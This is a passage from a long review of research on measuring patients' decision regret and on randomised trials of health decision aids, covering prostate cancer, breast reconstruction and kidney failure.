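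Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2011), in *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*, reviewed 32 articles and analysed the content of existing regret questionnaires. They concluded that these questionnaires do not measure regret comprehensively.

*People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* divides regret into four types, about the outcome, the option, the process and the patient's own role, and says the DRS covers only the first two. A woman may think a knee replacement was the right choice but wish she had not left the decision to her surgeon. She could truthfully give the most favourable answer to all five items and score 0. Regret like hers may be common, because about half of the people in the paper's survey said their role in the decision was not the one they had wanted.

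The wording of a question also affects how many people seem to have regrets. *A systematic review of the factors associated with regret post-cancer treatment* (Szproch and Maguire, 2022) summarises 72 studies that used many different questions. In one, researchers asked 449 women with breast cancer whether they would do anything about their treatment differently, and reported that 43% had regrets. In another, 154 women with breast cancer had an average DRS score of only 8.1. The two groups lived in different countries and may have had different experiences, but with the first question, a woman who merely wished she had asked for a second opinion would also be counted as having regrets.

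The questionnaire can also cause regret. *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of decisions about breast cancer surgery in which questions about regret made a patient feel regret as she thought back. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is plausible, since a patient who has never thought much about the treatment she turned down has to consider it to answer. Oman and colleagues call for a clearer definition of decision regret and better questions.

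The wording of the DRS is also ambiguous for relatives who decide on a patient's behalf. According to *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making*, thirteen studies gave next of kin the original DRS, which had been validated only in patients. The fourth item is about whether the choice "did me a lot of harm". A son who agreed to an operation that left his father disabled has to decide whether "me" refers to himself or his father.

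### How much regret people report

Most people report little regret. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* found an average DRS score of 16.5 across the 44 studies that reported one, which corresponds to answers between the most favourable and the mildly favourable option on each item. Scores were high for some decisions, though. The proportion of people scoring exactly 0 ranged from 14% to 98% in the 14 studies that reported it.

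Four later studies show a similar range. Two are the Canadian primary care study by Becerra-Perez and colleagues and the chronic pain survey. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* followed men with prostate cancer who had received two forms of radiotherapy. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* (Andersen, Butler and colleagues, 2023) studied surrogates, who make decisions for patients too ill to decide for themselves.

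| Study | People | When they answered | Typical score | Scored 0 | Scored 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care patients | 258 | Two weeks after the consultation | Mean 11.7 | 43% | 12% |
| Men who had radiotherapy | 108 | Median of four years after treatment | Mean 11 | 49% | 12% |
| Intensive care surrogates | 748 | Six months after the hospital stay | Median 15 | 27% | 19% |
| People with chronic pain | 1,373 | No fixed time | Mean 28.8 | 16% | 50% |

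The figure for chronic pain is high partly because the researchers asked each person about the most difficult decision they had faced. The 276 people who did not report one have no regret score. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have raised the results. Decisions about stopping treatment had the highest average, 41.2, but the survey did not record whether those people had stopped or continued, so we can't tell which choice they regretted.

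In the primary care study, patients rated their regret about a decision from an ordinary consultation. Those with the highest scores most often mentioned referrals to a surgeon, spinal decompression treatment, starting or continuing a medicine, and waiting to see a specialist. Those with the lowest scores most often mentioned pregnancy care, annual check-ups and follow-up for long-term conditions. Few people would regret an annual check-up even if their doctor explained it badly, so a low score does not necessarily mean the decision was well explained.

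Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare because researchers choose different cut-offs. In *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, "high" regret was a DRS score of 10 or more. In *Decision regret related to urinary diversion choices after cystectomy*, a study of people whose bladders had been removed because of cancer, 61% had "moderate and severe" regret, defined as a score of 25 or more. A patient who gave the mildly favourable answer to every item would be in that group.

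### Results and expectations

Andersen and colleagues studied surrogates who had made decisions about life support. They based their analysis on decision justification theory and included the decision process, the options chosen and the patient's outcome. Surrogates whose relative or friend had died or was severely disabled after six months scored 10.1 points higher on regret than the others (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 17.0). No other factor in the analysis was clearly associated with regret, including whether the patient had left written instructions or the surrogate had made such decisions before.

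When the researchers left patient outcomes out of the analysis, regret was 6.3 points higher among surrogates of patients whose life support had been limited, and 3.0 points higher where a palliative care team had been consulted. These surrogates may have felt responsible for the death. But doctors mostly limit life support and consult palliative care when a patient is likely to die, so both differences may partly reflect the patients' outcomes.

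The patient's outcome still leaves most regret unexplained. Together, the factors in the first analysis accounted for only 6% of the variation in scores, and those in the second for 3%. Many surrogates whose relative died reported little regret, and some whose relative recovered reported a lot.

Researchers have tracked regret for longer in prostate cancer. A man whose cancer has not spread can often choose between surgery, radiotherapy and active surveillance, which means regular tests and treatment only if the cancer progresses. Survival may be similar, but surgery and radiotherapy can cause lasting urinary, bowel and sexual problems. *Association of treatment modality, functional outcomes, and baseline characteristics with treatment-related regret* (Wallis, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports on a large group of American men who had made this choice. According to Vanderbilt University Medical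 Center's *Prostate cancer treatment regret* (2021), 16% of those who had surgery regretted their treatment five years after diagnosis, compared with 11% of those who had radiotherapy and 7% of those under surveillance.

Wallis and colleagues attribute the differences in regret to how well the men functioned after treatment and what they had expected, so these figures don't necessarily mean that more of the men who had surgery chose badly. The men also chose their treatments rather than being randomly assigned to them, so the groups may have differed from the start.

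The strongest predictor of regret was how the treatment's benefits and side effects compared with what the man had expected. The ASCO Post's *Disconnect between expectations and outcomes major factor in treatment related regret* quotes the researchers' conclusion that this gap mattered more than urinary, bowel or sexual function. If two men are equally incontinent after surgery, the one who expected to be dry is more likely to regret the surgery. Howard would call this disappointment, not regret, but people don't seem to separate the two very well when they answer questions about regret.

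In interviews reported in *Undergoing radical treatment for prostate cancer and its impact on wellbeing*, some men whose cancer came back after radiotherapy believed that having the prostate removed would have prevented this. They may be right, but they can't know, and a man whose cancer returned after surgery might think the same about radiotherapy.

An unmet expectation can be a sign of a bad decision process, as when a man is surprised by erectile dysfunction because nobody told him that surgery often causes it. But he might instead have understood the risk and hoped to avoid it, or he might now remember his expectations as higher than they were. Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording what men expect before treatment, but men can report an unmet expectation only after they know the outcome.

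Disappointment doesn't always lead to much regret, either. The prostatectomy study surveyed 419 men in Germany and Austria a year after their prostates were removed. Of these men, 54% said their erectile function was worse than they had expected, and 23% said their incontinence was. Yet the average DRS score was only 9.0. Many of the men may have thought that removing the cancer was worth it. Men with worse function had more regret. Cancer recurrence was not associated with regret, but one year may be too soon for many cancers to have returned.

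Other studies also link function to regret, but the effects are modest. In the radiotherapy study, regret had a correlation of −0.31 with bowel function (about 10% of the variation) and −0.20 with urinary incontinence (about 4%). *Association of Patient Comorbidities With Treatment Regret* (Mali, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found regret in 11% of 981 men a year after treatment, and the odds were about twice as high among those whose bowel problems had worsened.

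### How the decision was made

If regret were a good proxy for the decision process, people who had better consultations would report less of it. Becerra-Perez and colleagues could test this without relying only on patients' impressions because they had recordings of the consultations. Trained coders used transcripts to rate how much each doctor involved the patient, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 24.6 for patients with no regret, 24.8 for those with mild regret and 25.0 for those with moderate to strong regret.

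Patients' own accounts of the same consultations did predict regret. The odds of being in a higher regret category were 3.4 times as high for patients with clinically significant decisional conflict, after adjusting for other factors. So regret was related to how patients felt about the decision but not to how observers rated the consultation. This is some of the most direct evidence against using regret as a proxy for a good process, but almost all the doctors involved their patients very little, so the study included few good consultations to compare with the bad ones.

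Patients who report being more involved in a decision usually regret it less. In the radiotherapy study, the correlation between regret and shared decision-making was −0.29, about as strong as for bowel function. CancerNetwork reports that in the study by Wallis and colleagues, men who described more participation in the decision had lower odds of later regret, with an odds ratio of 0.80. That finding is more convincing because the men described their participation at the start of the study, so side effects five years later could not have influenced their answers.

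In the chronic pain survey, people whose clinicians had decided alone scored 5.3 points higher for regret than people who had decided by themselves. But the prostate cancer studies cited by Selby and colleagues found less regret among men who were less involved. One explanation is that patients want different roles. In the survey, people who had the role they wanted scored 2.2 points lower than those who did not, whatever that role was.

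In the survey, people who had known nothing about the options beforehand also had regret scores 3.2 points lower than people who had known about all of them. The researchers suggest that those without prior knowledge relied on what their clinicians told them and had fewer alternatives to think about afterwards. The difference is small and based on people's recollections. But if the explanation is right, a decision aid could raise regret by teaching patients about options they would otherwise never have considered, even though most people would consider those patients better informed.

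### Asking about conflict and regret together

Decisional conflict predicts regret more consistently than almost anything else in these studies, but some of this association may arise because researchers measure both at the same time. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients* reports a survey of 309 cancer patients in China who had received a device for long-term access to a vein within the previous three months. Each patient completed the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) and an 18-item regret questionnaire in the same session. A DCS score 10 points higher was associated with a 5.3 percentage point higher probability of being in the group with the most regret.

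Suppose one of these patients had no doubts beforehand, and her device then became infected. When she now completes the DCS, she has to say whether she feels sure about what to choose, is satisfied with her decision and expects to stick with it. The infection gives her a reason to answer all three less favourably, and to say on the regret questionnaire that she made the wrong choice. Both scores rise, although she felt no conflict when she decided.

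The researchers did not collect data on infections, blood clots or blockages, so they could not check whether complications were affecting both scores. In the study of people whose bladders had been removed, the correlation between the DCS and the DRS was 0.707, so they shared half of their variation. The highest correlation between them in the 2003 validation was 0.52.

Other researchers have measured decisional conflict before regret, as the Chinese team recommends. *Factors influencing decision regret regarding placement of a PEG among substitute decision-makers*, a study in Japan of people deciding whether an older relative should have a feeding tube, included the DCS only in the first questionnaire. Becerra-Perez and colleagues measured conflict two weeks before regret and still found a clear association, so overlap within a single session can't be the whole explanation. But their patients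 completed the DCS after the decision, when some may already have been having second thoughts.

### Anxiety and the passing of time

Most studies that link regret to anxiety can't show which causes the other. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out by following 227 surrogates in Shanghai, each responsible for a patient whose consciousness had been impaired for at least 28 days after a stroke, head injury or brain tumour. The surrogates completed the Decision Regret Scale (DRS) and an anxiety and depression questionnaire one, three and six months after the patient lost normal consciousness.

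The researchers used a cross-lagged analysis, which predicts anxiety at three months from both anxiety and regret at one month, and predicts regret at three months from the same two measures. If early regret helps to predict later anxiety among people who were equally anxious at one month, that is some evidence that regret contributes to anxiety.

Between one and three months, regret and anxiety predicted each other. Surrogates with DRS scores above 25 tended to become more anxious than their earlier anxiety would suggest, and more anxious surrogates were more likely to have high regret later. The results for depression were similar. Between three and six months, only anxiety predicted later regret.

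This suggests that mood affects regret scores, and that the two are not linked only because regret affects mood. But the evidence is limited, because the analysis excluded surrogates whose patients died and did not adjust for how the patient was doing. A patient's decline could cause both anxiety and regret in the surrogate. The path from regret to anxiety may also have persisted in the second period, even though it was not statistically significant. Regret scores at three and six months had a correlation of 0.90, so most surrogates kept roughly the same position relative to the others, which left little change to explain.

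Average anxiety fell steadily, from 12.7 to 10.5 to 8.9 on a 21-point scale, while average regret rose from 15.2 at one month to 19.2 at three months, then fell to 13.6 at six. If anxiety were the main cause of regret, we would expect regret to have fallen throughout. Perhaps the surrogates took a few months to see that the patient was not going to recover, and a few more to accept it.

The date of a follow-up can change the result. These surrogates' average regret score was about 40% higher at three months than at six. Regret may be more stable later. Among the men followed by Wallis and colleagues, 13% had regrets at both three and five years, according to AUANews' *Making the right choice*. Gonçalves notes that some researchers recommend distinguishing immediate from delayed regret.

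The timing of a survey could even change which treatment people seem to regret more. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* cites research in which people looking back over the past week mostly recalled regrets about things they had done, while people looking back over a longer period more often mentioned things they had not done. If the same is true of knee osteoarthritis, regret might be higher among patients who had surgery when measured soon after the decision, but higher among those who put it off when measured years later. A trial with only one follow-up would not detect this change.

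### How the influences compare

None of these studies separates how much of a regret score comes from process, outcome, mood and timing, and combining their figures would be misleading because they studied different people. But the figures give a rough idea of how large the differences in scores are. In intensive care, a poor outcome was associated with a 10-point difference, equivalent to moving two of the five answers by one step each. In the chronic pain survey, a typical difference in decisional conflict (one standard deviation) was associated with 8.9 points. Scores in Shanghai changed by about 4 to 6 points over time.

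Individual scores vary much more than this, with standard deviations of about 14 to 21 points in most of these studies. The outcome's effect on regret seems to be the best supported, because researchers can often establish the outcome without asking the patient how she feels about her decision. Her impression of the decision process may matter nearly as much, but it is hard to separate from her mood and from what happened later. There is little evidence that regret tracks the quality of the process as judged by an outsider. Much of the variation is unexplained, and some of it may reflect personality or how people use questionnaires.

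### Why so many scores are near zero

Many people score 0 because they made a reasonable choice and it went well. But the DRS also has a floor at 0. A patient who is fairly pleased with her decision and one who thinks it saved her life can both give the most favourable answer to every item, and they then get the same score.

Patients may also be reluctant to criticise their care. The researchers in the primary care study suspected that some patients did not want to damage their relationship with their doctor. Patients in the Chinese study of devices answered questions face to face, possibly from people involved in their care. The primary care researchers also thought two weeks might be too short for regret to develop or for complications to appear. Scores could be lower still if patients rationalise their decisions.

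The floor at 0 makes differences between groups harder to detect and interpret. Becerra-Perez and colleagues found the scores so unevenly distributed that they grouped them into three categories for analysis. In a trial with similar patients, no decision aid could lower the scores of the roughly 43% who would score 0 without it, so any improvement in the average would have to come from the rest.

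An invented example shows why that average can mislead. Suppose 45 of 100 patients score 0, 43 score 15 and 12 score 45, for an average of 11.9. One decision aid helps four of the 12 patients with the most regret choose an option that suits them better. Their scores fall from 45 to 15, which lowers the average by 1.2 points. A second aid does nothing for those 12 but makes 24 of the patients with mild regret slightly more confident. Each of them changes one answer from "agree" to "strongly agree" that the decision was right, which lowers their score by 5 points and the average again by 1.2. In a trial that reported only the average, the two aids would appear equally effective.

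## Randomised trials of conventional decision aids: effects on conflict and regret

In real trials, the average fall in regret is about as small as in that invented example. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results of the Cochrane review mentioned earlier, which compared decision aids with usual care in 209 trials. Researchers measured regret in 22 of these trials, and people who had used an aid scored 1.23 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the aids taught people a good deal and reduced some kinds of decisional conflict, which, according to the Ottawa framework, should have reduced regret too.

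### Results of the Cochrane review

The trials covered 71 decisions, most often about heart and circulation treatments, cancer screening and cancer treatment. "Usual care" ranged from general information about the condition to nothing.

| Outcome | With a decision aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 higher | 107 | 25,492 |
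| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | 7,796 |
| Informed, values-congruent choice | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | 9,377 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | 10.02 points lower | 7.74 to 12.31 lower | 58 | 12,104 |
| Conflict from unclear values (0 to 100) | 7.86 points lower | 6.02 to 9.69 lower | 55 | 11,880 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | 4,348 |
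| Decision regret (0 to 100) | 1.23 points lower | 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher | 22 | 3,707 |

The two conflict results come from three-item subscales of the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS), where moving one answer by one step changes the score by 8.3 points. On average, patients with an aid therefore felt better informed by slightly more than one step on one item. On the Decision Regret Scale (DRS), one step changes the score by 5 points, so a difference of 1.23 is equivalent to about one patient in four changing one answer by one step.

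A values-congruent choice is an informed choice that matches what the person said mattered most to her. Of these outcomes, it is the closest to decision quality, but only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to the result. Stacey and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for this result and high for the others in the table.

### Regret as a possible harm

Stacey and colleagues list regret under adverse outcomes, as a possible side effect of decision aids. Van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues, who ran one of the prostate cancer trials described below, write that some physicians hesitate to share all the information about outcomes because they fear it will reduce hope or increase regret.

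Decision aids probably don't increase average regret by any amount that matters, because the upper end of the confidence interval is a rise of 0.59 points. In its summary for the public, Cochrane says it is confident that the aids cause no unwanted effects such as regret.

"No difference" is a less satisfactory answer to the question of whether aids reduce regret. The interval also includes a fall of 3 points, which could represent a large benefit to a small number of people.

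There is very little evidence on whether decision aids affect regret about screening decisions. *Mixed-Method Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Shared Decision-Making Tools for Cancer Screening* covered 21 studies, of which two measured regret. One of the two found less regret with the tool, but it had a high risk of bias. *Impact of Online Interactive Decision Tools on Women’s Decision-Making* (Villain, Downham and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tools for women considering breast screening. Women who used one type of tool were 23% less likely to have decisional conflict, but the review did not pool results for regret because it combined only trials with similar measures.

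### How a benefit can disappear in the average

Most patients would choose the same option with or without a decision aid. Suppose that an aid leads one patient in ten to switch to an option that suits her better, and that she regrets it 20 points less than she would have regretted the other one. If nobody else's regret changes, the average falls by

0.10 × 20 = 2 points.

Twenty points is a large difference, equivalent to moving four of the five answers by one step and about twice the difference associated with a poor outcome in the study by Andersen and colleagues. But a fall of 2 points in the average is well within the Cochrane interval. The interval is also consistent with 15% of patients switching and benefiting this much, which would lower the average by 3 points, but not with 20% doing so.

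A single trial has little chance of detecting such a change. Regret scores often have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and with that much variation a trial needs roughly 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. The 22 trials in the review each had about 170 people in total.

A small rise in regret among the other patients could also hide the benefit. In the Canadian chronic pain survey, people who had known about all their options beforehand reported slightly more regret than people who had known about none. If an aid had a similar effect and added 1 point of regret for each of the nine patients in ten who didn't switch, the net fall would be 1.1 points, close to the 1.23 that the trials found. This doesn't show that the aids had either effect, because the trials might also have produced a combined result of 1.23 if the aids had no effect on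 regret.

Values-congruent choices became 1.75 times as common with decision aids, but this need not mean that far more than one patient in ten switched options. If 30 of every 100 people made such a choice with usual care, about 53 would do so with an aid, but many of the extra 23 may have chosen the same option they would have chosen without it. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) explains in a summary of the review that most of these trials used a measure that combines knowledge, attitude and uptake. A woman who favours screening and attends, but fails the knowledge test, does not count as having made an informed choice. If she reads a decision aid, passes the test and still attends, she does count, but she has had the same mammogram and has no obvious reason to regret it less.

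Even when a decision aid changes a patient's choice, it may not reduce regret. Carol, the misinformed carer, was delighted with her knee replacement. A decision aid would probably have led her to choose exercise, which would have been a better decision, but her regret score was already low and might not have fallen.

The calculation applies only to effects concentrated in a few people. Knowledge rose by almost 12 points on average, and probably in a large share of patients. If knowing more reduced regret by itself, many of them would have benefited a little, and the review's results allow an average benefit of no more than about 3 points. Low scores only partly explain why the benefit is so small. If half of all patients score 0 and cannot improve, as in *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, a 3-point fall in the average requires a 6-point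 fall among the rest, which is still modest. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that informing people does not greatly reduce their regret, but poor evidence about regret among patients who received a different treatment because of an aid.

Studying people who are still undecided can reduce the dilution. *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers*, a review about women with an inherited high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, describes a trial in which an aid clearly reduced decisional conflict among women who were undecided when they joined. The reduction was smaller among those who had already decided, and could have been due to chance.

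### A prostate cancer trial with separate regret scales

Dutch researchers tested whether the DRS failed to detect a change in one particular kind of regret. In *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects of decisional*, Van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 240 men who could have either surgery or radiotherapy to usual care with or without a decision aid. A researcher went through the aid with each man in a separate appointment. It showed, for example, that 70 of 100 men have few or no erections two years after surgery, compared with 40 of 100 after external radiotherapy, while severe bowel problems affect 2 of 100 after surgery and 9 of 100 after radiotherapy.

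The researchers wrote 18 statements and divided them into separate scales for process, option and outcome regret, each scored from 1 (no regret) to 5 (strong regret). The men answered the process questions about two weeks after joining the trial, after choosing a treatment but before having it, so their answers could not reflect how it turned out. They answered the other questions, along with the DRS, six and twelve months after treatment.

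| Scale | When | Decision aid | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process regret (1 to 5) | Before treatment | 1.85 | 1.83 |
| Option regret (1 to 5) | 12 months | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Outcome regret (1 to 5) | 12 months | 2.16 | 2.29 |
| DRS (0 to 100) | 6 months | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| DRS (0 to 100) | 12 months | 16.1 | 19.4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The aid did change which treatments men chose, and more of the men who used it said that they had taken part in the decision (95%, compared with 83%). So the absence of a clear effect on regret cannot be explained by the aid having no effect at all. But the trial was small, and from the published figures, the aid's effect on DRS scores at twelve months could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 8 points to an increase of about 2.

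Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues had also planned to look separately at men with serious side effects, because two theories make conflicting predictions about their regret. Decision justification theory predicts less regret among those who decided carefully. Other researchers have argued that patients are vulnerable and may prefer to leave responsibility to someone else, in which case men who took part in the decision should regret a bad result more.

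About two thirds of the men in each group had serious side effects, defined as a large drop in urinary, bowel or sexual function. Among men with these side effects, the average DRS score was 17.8 with the aid and 23.9 without it (p = 0.061). Among the other men, it was 11.4 with the aid and 12.8 without it. The pattern was the same when the analysis included only men who had had surgery, so a difference in treatment is unlikely to explain it.

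This weakly favours decision justification theory. The result just missed statistical significance, and the groups were too small to show that the aid helped men with side effects more than it helped the others. The two groups also had almost identical process regret, which is odd. If the aid later protected men from self-blame by making their decisions more careful, we might expect them to have felt better informed when they chose, and they didn't. In a further exploratory analysis of men with side effects, those with intermediate-risk or high-risk cancer had less option regret if they had used the aid, but those with low-risk cancer had more (1.77, compared with 1.53). Only 16 men in the whole decision aid group had high-risk cancer, so we should give this finding little weight.

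If the benefit to men with side effects is real, averaging across all patients would dilute it too. In a trial where only one patient in five had a bad result, a 6-point difference among those patients would move the average by 1.2 points.

### Other prostate cancer trials

*Decision aid program affect regret in patients with prostate cancer treatment* (Adnan, Utomo and Pramaningtyas, 2024) reviewed five trials, including the Dutch one. The other four tested quite different kinds of support.

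| Country | Support tested | Last follow-up | Regret with support | Regret without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Exercises to clarify values, added to information | 12 to 18 months after the decision | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Scotland | A personal "navigator" who helped men frame their questions | 6 months | 10.8 | 17.1 |
| Netherlands | Online decision aid | 12 months | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| United States | Online aid based on each man's preferences and concerns | 6 months | 14.4 | 17.1 |

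The differences in Canada and Scotland were statistically significant, but the Canadian one was tiny, at about a quarter of one step on one item. The Scottish difference was larger, but it came from 123 men, and the support included personal help. A man may regret his treatment less because someone took an interest in him, whether or not he made a better choice.

Adnan and colleagues conclude that decision aids may affect regret, particularly in the long term. Their conclusion about the long term depends on the Canadian trial, since neither Dutch trial found a significant difference after a year. *Longitudinal regret and information satisfaction after deciding (2019)* reports the second Dutch trial, which randomly assigned 18 hospitals so that all the men at a hospital received the same kind of counselling. A year later, 15% of the men regretted their choice and 36% were dissatisfied with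 the information they had received, whether or not they had used the aid. Men with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were more likely to report regret and dissatisfaction.

The American trial tests the link from conflict to regret. According to *Decision regret, adverse outcomes, and treatment choice*, the same tool had already been shown to lower decisional conflict, but average regret was not significantly lower six months later. Adnan and colleagues report that Black men did seem to have less regret with the tool, but this is a subgroup result that another trial would need to confirm.

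*Effects of a patient decision aid for nonmetastatic prostate cancer* (Huber, Karschuck and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which randomly assigned 1,115 men at 116 German centres to an online decision aid or a printed brochure. It found no difference between the groups in the treatments men chose, the main outcome, or in knowledge, decisional conflict or regret. The online aid did affect how care was organised, with consultations nine minutes shorter and more men seeing a radiotherapist.

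The brochure was a demanding comparison. *Urologists' Estimation of Online Support Group Utilization Behavior of Their Patients*, a further analysis of the same trial, describes it as over 100 pages long and based on the same national guideline as the online aid. Men in both groups could learn the same facts, and they had similar knowledge when the researchers tested them. Because the groups didn't differ in knowledge or treatment, there was little reason to expect their regret to differ. The trial shows that this website was not clearly better than a good brochure, but it can't show how regret changes when people make better decisions.

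AAFP notes that the trials in the Cochrane review measured regret only weeks to months after the decision, which may be too early for some patients. Short follow-up is a weaker explanation for the results of both Dutch prostate trials, which continued for a year, and of Huber and colleagues, who measured their main outcome after 14 months. Effects could still appear later, when more cancers have returned. Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues had too few recurrences in the first year to study them separately.

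### Breast reconstruction

A woman who has a breast removed because of cancer can have it reconstructed with an implant or her own tissue, during the same operation or later, or can choose no reconstruction. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2024) combined seven trials involving 579 women in *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids*. Women who used a web-based aid had DCS scores 5.43 points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 8.87 lower). Their regret scores were 1.55 points lower, with an interval from 6.00 lower to 2.90 higher. The researchers rated the quality of the evidence as low.

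The trials were too small to distinguish a strong causal link between conflict and regret from no link. In the chronic pain survey, regret was 8.9 points higher for each standard deviation increase in conflict. If a standard deviation on the DCS is about 18 points, the 5.43-point fall in conflict is 0.3 standard deviations. If the whole association were causal, regret should have fallen by about 2.7 points, which is well within the interval.

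Jansen, Henskens and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 134 women at one Dutch hospital, reported in *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*. All the women in the decision aid group completed the aid before they first saw the plastic surgeon. Just after deciding, they had an average DCS score of 17, compared with 20 in the other group. A year after surgery, average regret was 16 in both groups.

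The researchers had expected more conflict. They planned the trial assuming that women without the aid would score 34, as in an earlier study, and that the aid might lower this by 8 points. But the average score with standard care was already better than that of someone who answers "agree" to every item. Standard care included leaflets, a website and a consultation of about 43 minutes with photographs and drawings. This left little for the aid to improve, at least on this scale.

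Choices did not clearly change either. In the decision aid group, 15% of women decided against reconstruction, compared with 25% in the other group, but with about 60 women in each group this difference could be chance. The interval for the difference in regret ran from 7.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher, so the trial could have missed even a substantial effect.

Jansen and colleagues conclude that both approaches supported the women's decisions effectively. They may be right, but low conflict and low regret are not enough to establish this. The trial did not report what the women knew about their options or whether each woman's operation matched her priorities. The scores might have been just as good if the surgeons had given every woman the same confident but one-sided account.

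### Studies without a control group

Some researchers draw much more favourable conclusions from studies in which everyone used the aid. Bugeja, Athey and Jha (2025), in *Patient Decision Aids for Pelvic Floor Surgery and Impact on Decisional Conflict*, tested three aids published by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. One hundred women considering surgery for prolapse or urinary incontinence filled in the DCS once, at the clinic visit after receiving an aid. The median scores for the three aids were all very low, at 0.8, 6.3 and 7.8, and the researchers call this "compelling evidence" in the aids' favour.

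But there were no earlier scores to compare these with, and there was no group without an aid because NICE guidelines call for the aids in every case. The women had also talked to their clinicians and may have read other material, as Bugeja and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore can't tell what the women would have scored without an aid.

The high scores are more informative. Twenty-one women scored 25 or more, and 14 of them had already consented to surgery. A clinician who saw those 14 women's scores could ask them before the operation what was still troubling them.

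Measuring decisional conflict before patients use an aid improves a study, but not by much. Karschuck, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, studied routine users of the aid from the large German trial. The average DCS score fell from 37.5 just before use to 20.1 just after, and distress fell from 6.2 to 3.1 on a 10-point scale. The researchers suggest that their randomised trial missed these benefits because the benefits fade within four weeks.

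This is possible, but the men in the trial's other group had read a brochure, which may have lowered their conflict by a similar amount. A before-and-after study also has other weaknesses. People often look for information when they feel most uncertain, and some would soon have felt better anyway. Answering the same questions twice in one sitting may change the answers, especially when patients can see that the software is meant to help. Only 880 of the 2,245 users (39%) had complete data, and men who found the aid confusing may have been less likely to finish.

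In other studies, the change in conflict without an aid varied widely. In one trial of women with BRCA mutations, average conflict fell from 25.6 at three months to 21.5 at twelve months with an aid, and from 26.8 to 21.0 without one. But in a prostate cancer trial cited by Karschuck and colleagues, conflict fell from 53.0 to 31.2 with an aid and stayed around 50 without one, so the aid probably caused the fall.

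The German study is more useful than most of its kind because it included a knowledge test. The average number of correct answers rose from 2.3 to 3.0 out of five, but the men did worse on one question. The share who knew that surgery is more likely than radiotherapy to cause urine leakage fell from 59% before using the aid to 34% afterwards. The aid's videos give the risk of severe leakage as 9 in 100 after surgery and 4 to 6 in 100 after radiotherapy, and the researchers suspect that many men saw this difference as too small to matter. The men's scores for feeling uninformed fell by more than half. Many of them therefore felt better informed while being wrong about a side effect that could matter to their choice.

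### Counselling with and without an aid

A study of older people with kidney failure in Singapore shows how much conflict can fall without a decision aid. Patients could choose dialysis or conservative management, which treats symptoms without dialysis. For people over 75, dialysis adds little survival time on average and leads to more hospital stays, so the decision depends heavily on what the patient values.

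Ozdemir, Choong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, compared standard counselling with counselling that included a web-based aid. In 2021 and 2022, 52 patients received standard counselling, and in 2023 and 2024, 23 received counselling with the aid. The researchers did not randomise patients, partly because the hospitals were uncomfortable about withholding the aid once it existed.

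| Group | DCS before counselling | DCS after counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, standard counselling | 56.63 | 9.90 |
| Patients, counselling with the aid | 43.48 | 9.35 |
| Caregivers, standard counselling | 50.09 | 9.17 |
| Caregivers, counselling with the aid | 55.00 | 1.15 |

Patients' conflict fell by 34 points with the aid, but fell even further with counselling alone. Without the counselling-only group, the researchers could easily have credited the aid with the fall. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the aid made almost no difference to patients' conflict (0.05 points lower, with an interval from 2.57 lower to 2.47 higher). Caregivers' conflict fell by an extra 4.5 points with the aid, although only 14 caregivers were in that group. The researchers did not measure regret.

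The researchers also asked whether patients knew about conservative management. After standard counselling, which concentrated on dialysis and transplants, 31% still didn't know that it was an option. Yet the group's average DCS score was 9.90, far below the 25 that O'Connor associates with being ready to act. Some of these patients must have felt sure about choosing dialysis without knowing that they could decline it. With the aid, 83% knew about conservative management, and fewer patients had started dialysis six months later. The groups were small and the researchers call their findings preliminary, but the aid seems to have changed what patients knew and which treatment they received, with almost no effect on their conflict scores.

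## How decision aids change which option people choose

Whether the change in treatment in the Singapore study was good for the patients depends on why they chose differently.

A decision aid can change uptake, the share of people who choose or receive an option, by correcting false beliefs. Carol would probably have chosen exercise if an aid had corrected her beliefs. An aid can also help people work out what they want. A man who knows the facts but usually does whatever his doctor suggests might rate each benefit and harm, realise how much he wants to hike again, and ask for surgery. An aid can also steer people through its wording, order or emphasis. If it spends two pages on surgical complications and one sentence on pain relief, it could put patients off surgery without stating anything false.

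We can't tell from uptake figures alone which of these happened. If many patients share a false belief, correcting it should move choices mostly in one direction and mainly among the patients who held it. Researchers can look for this by testing knowledge or by giving two groups aids that differ in a single fact.

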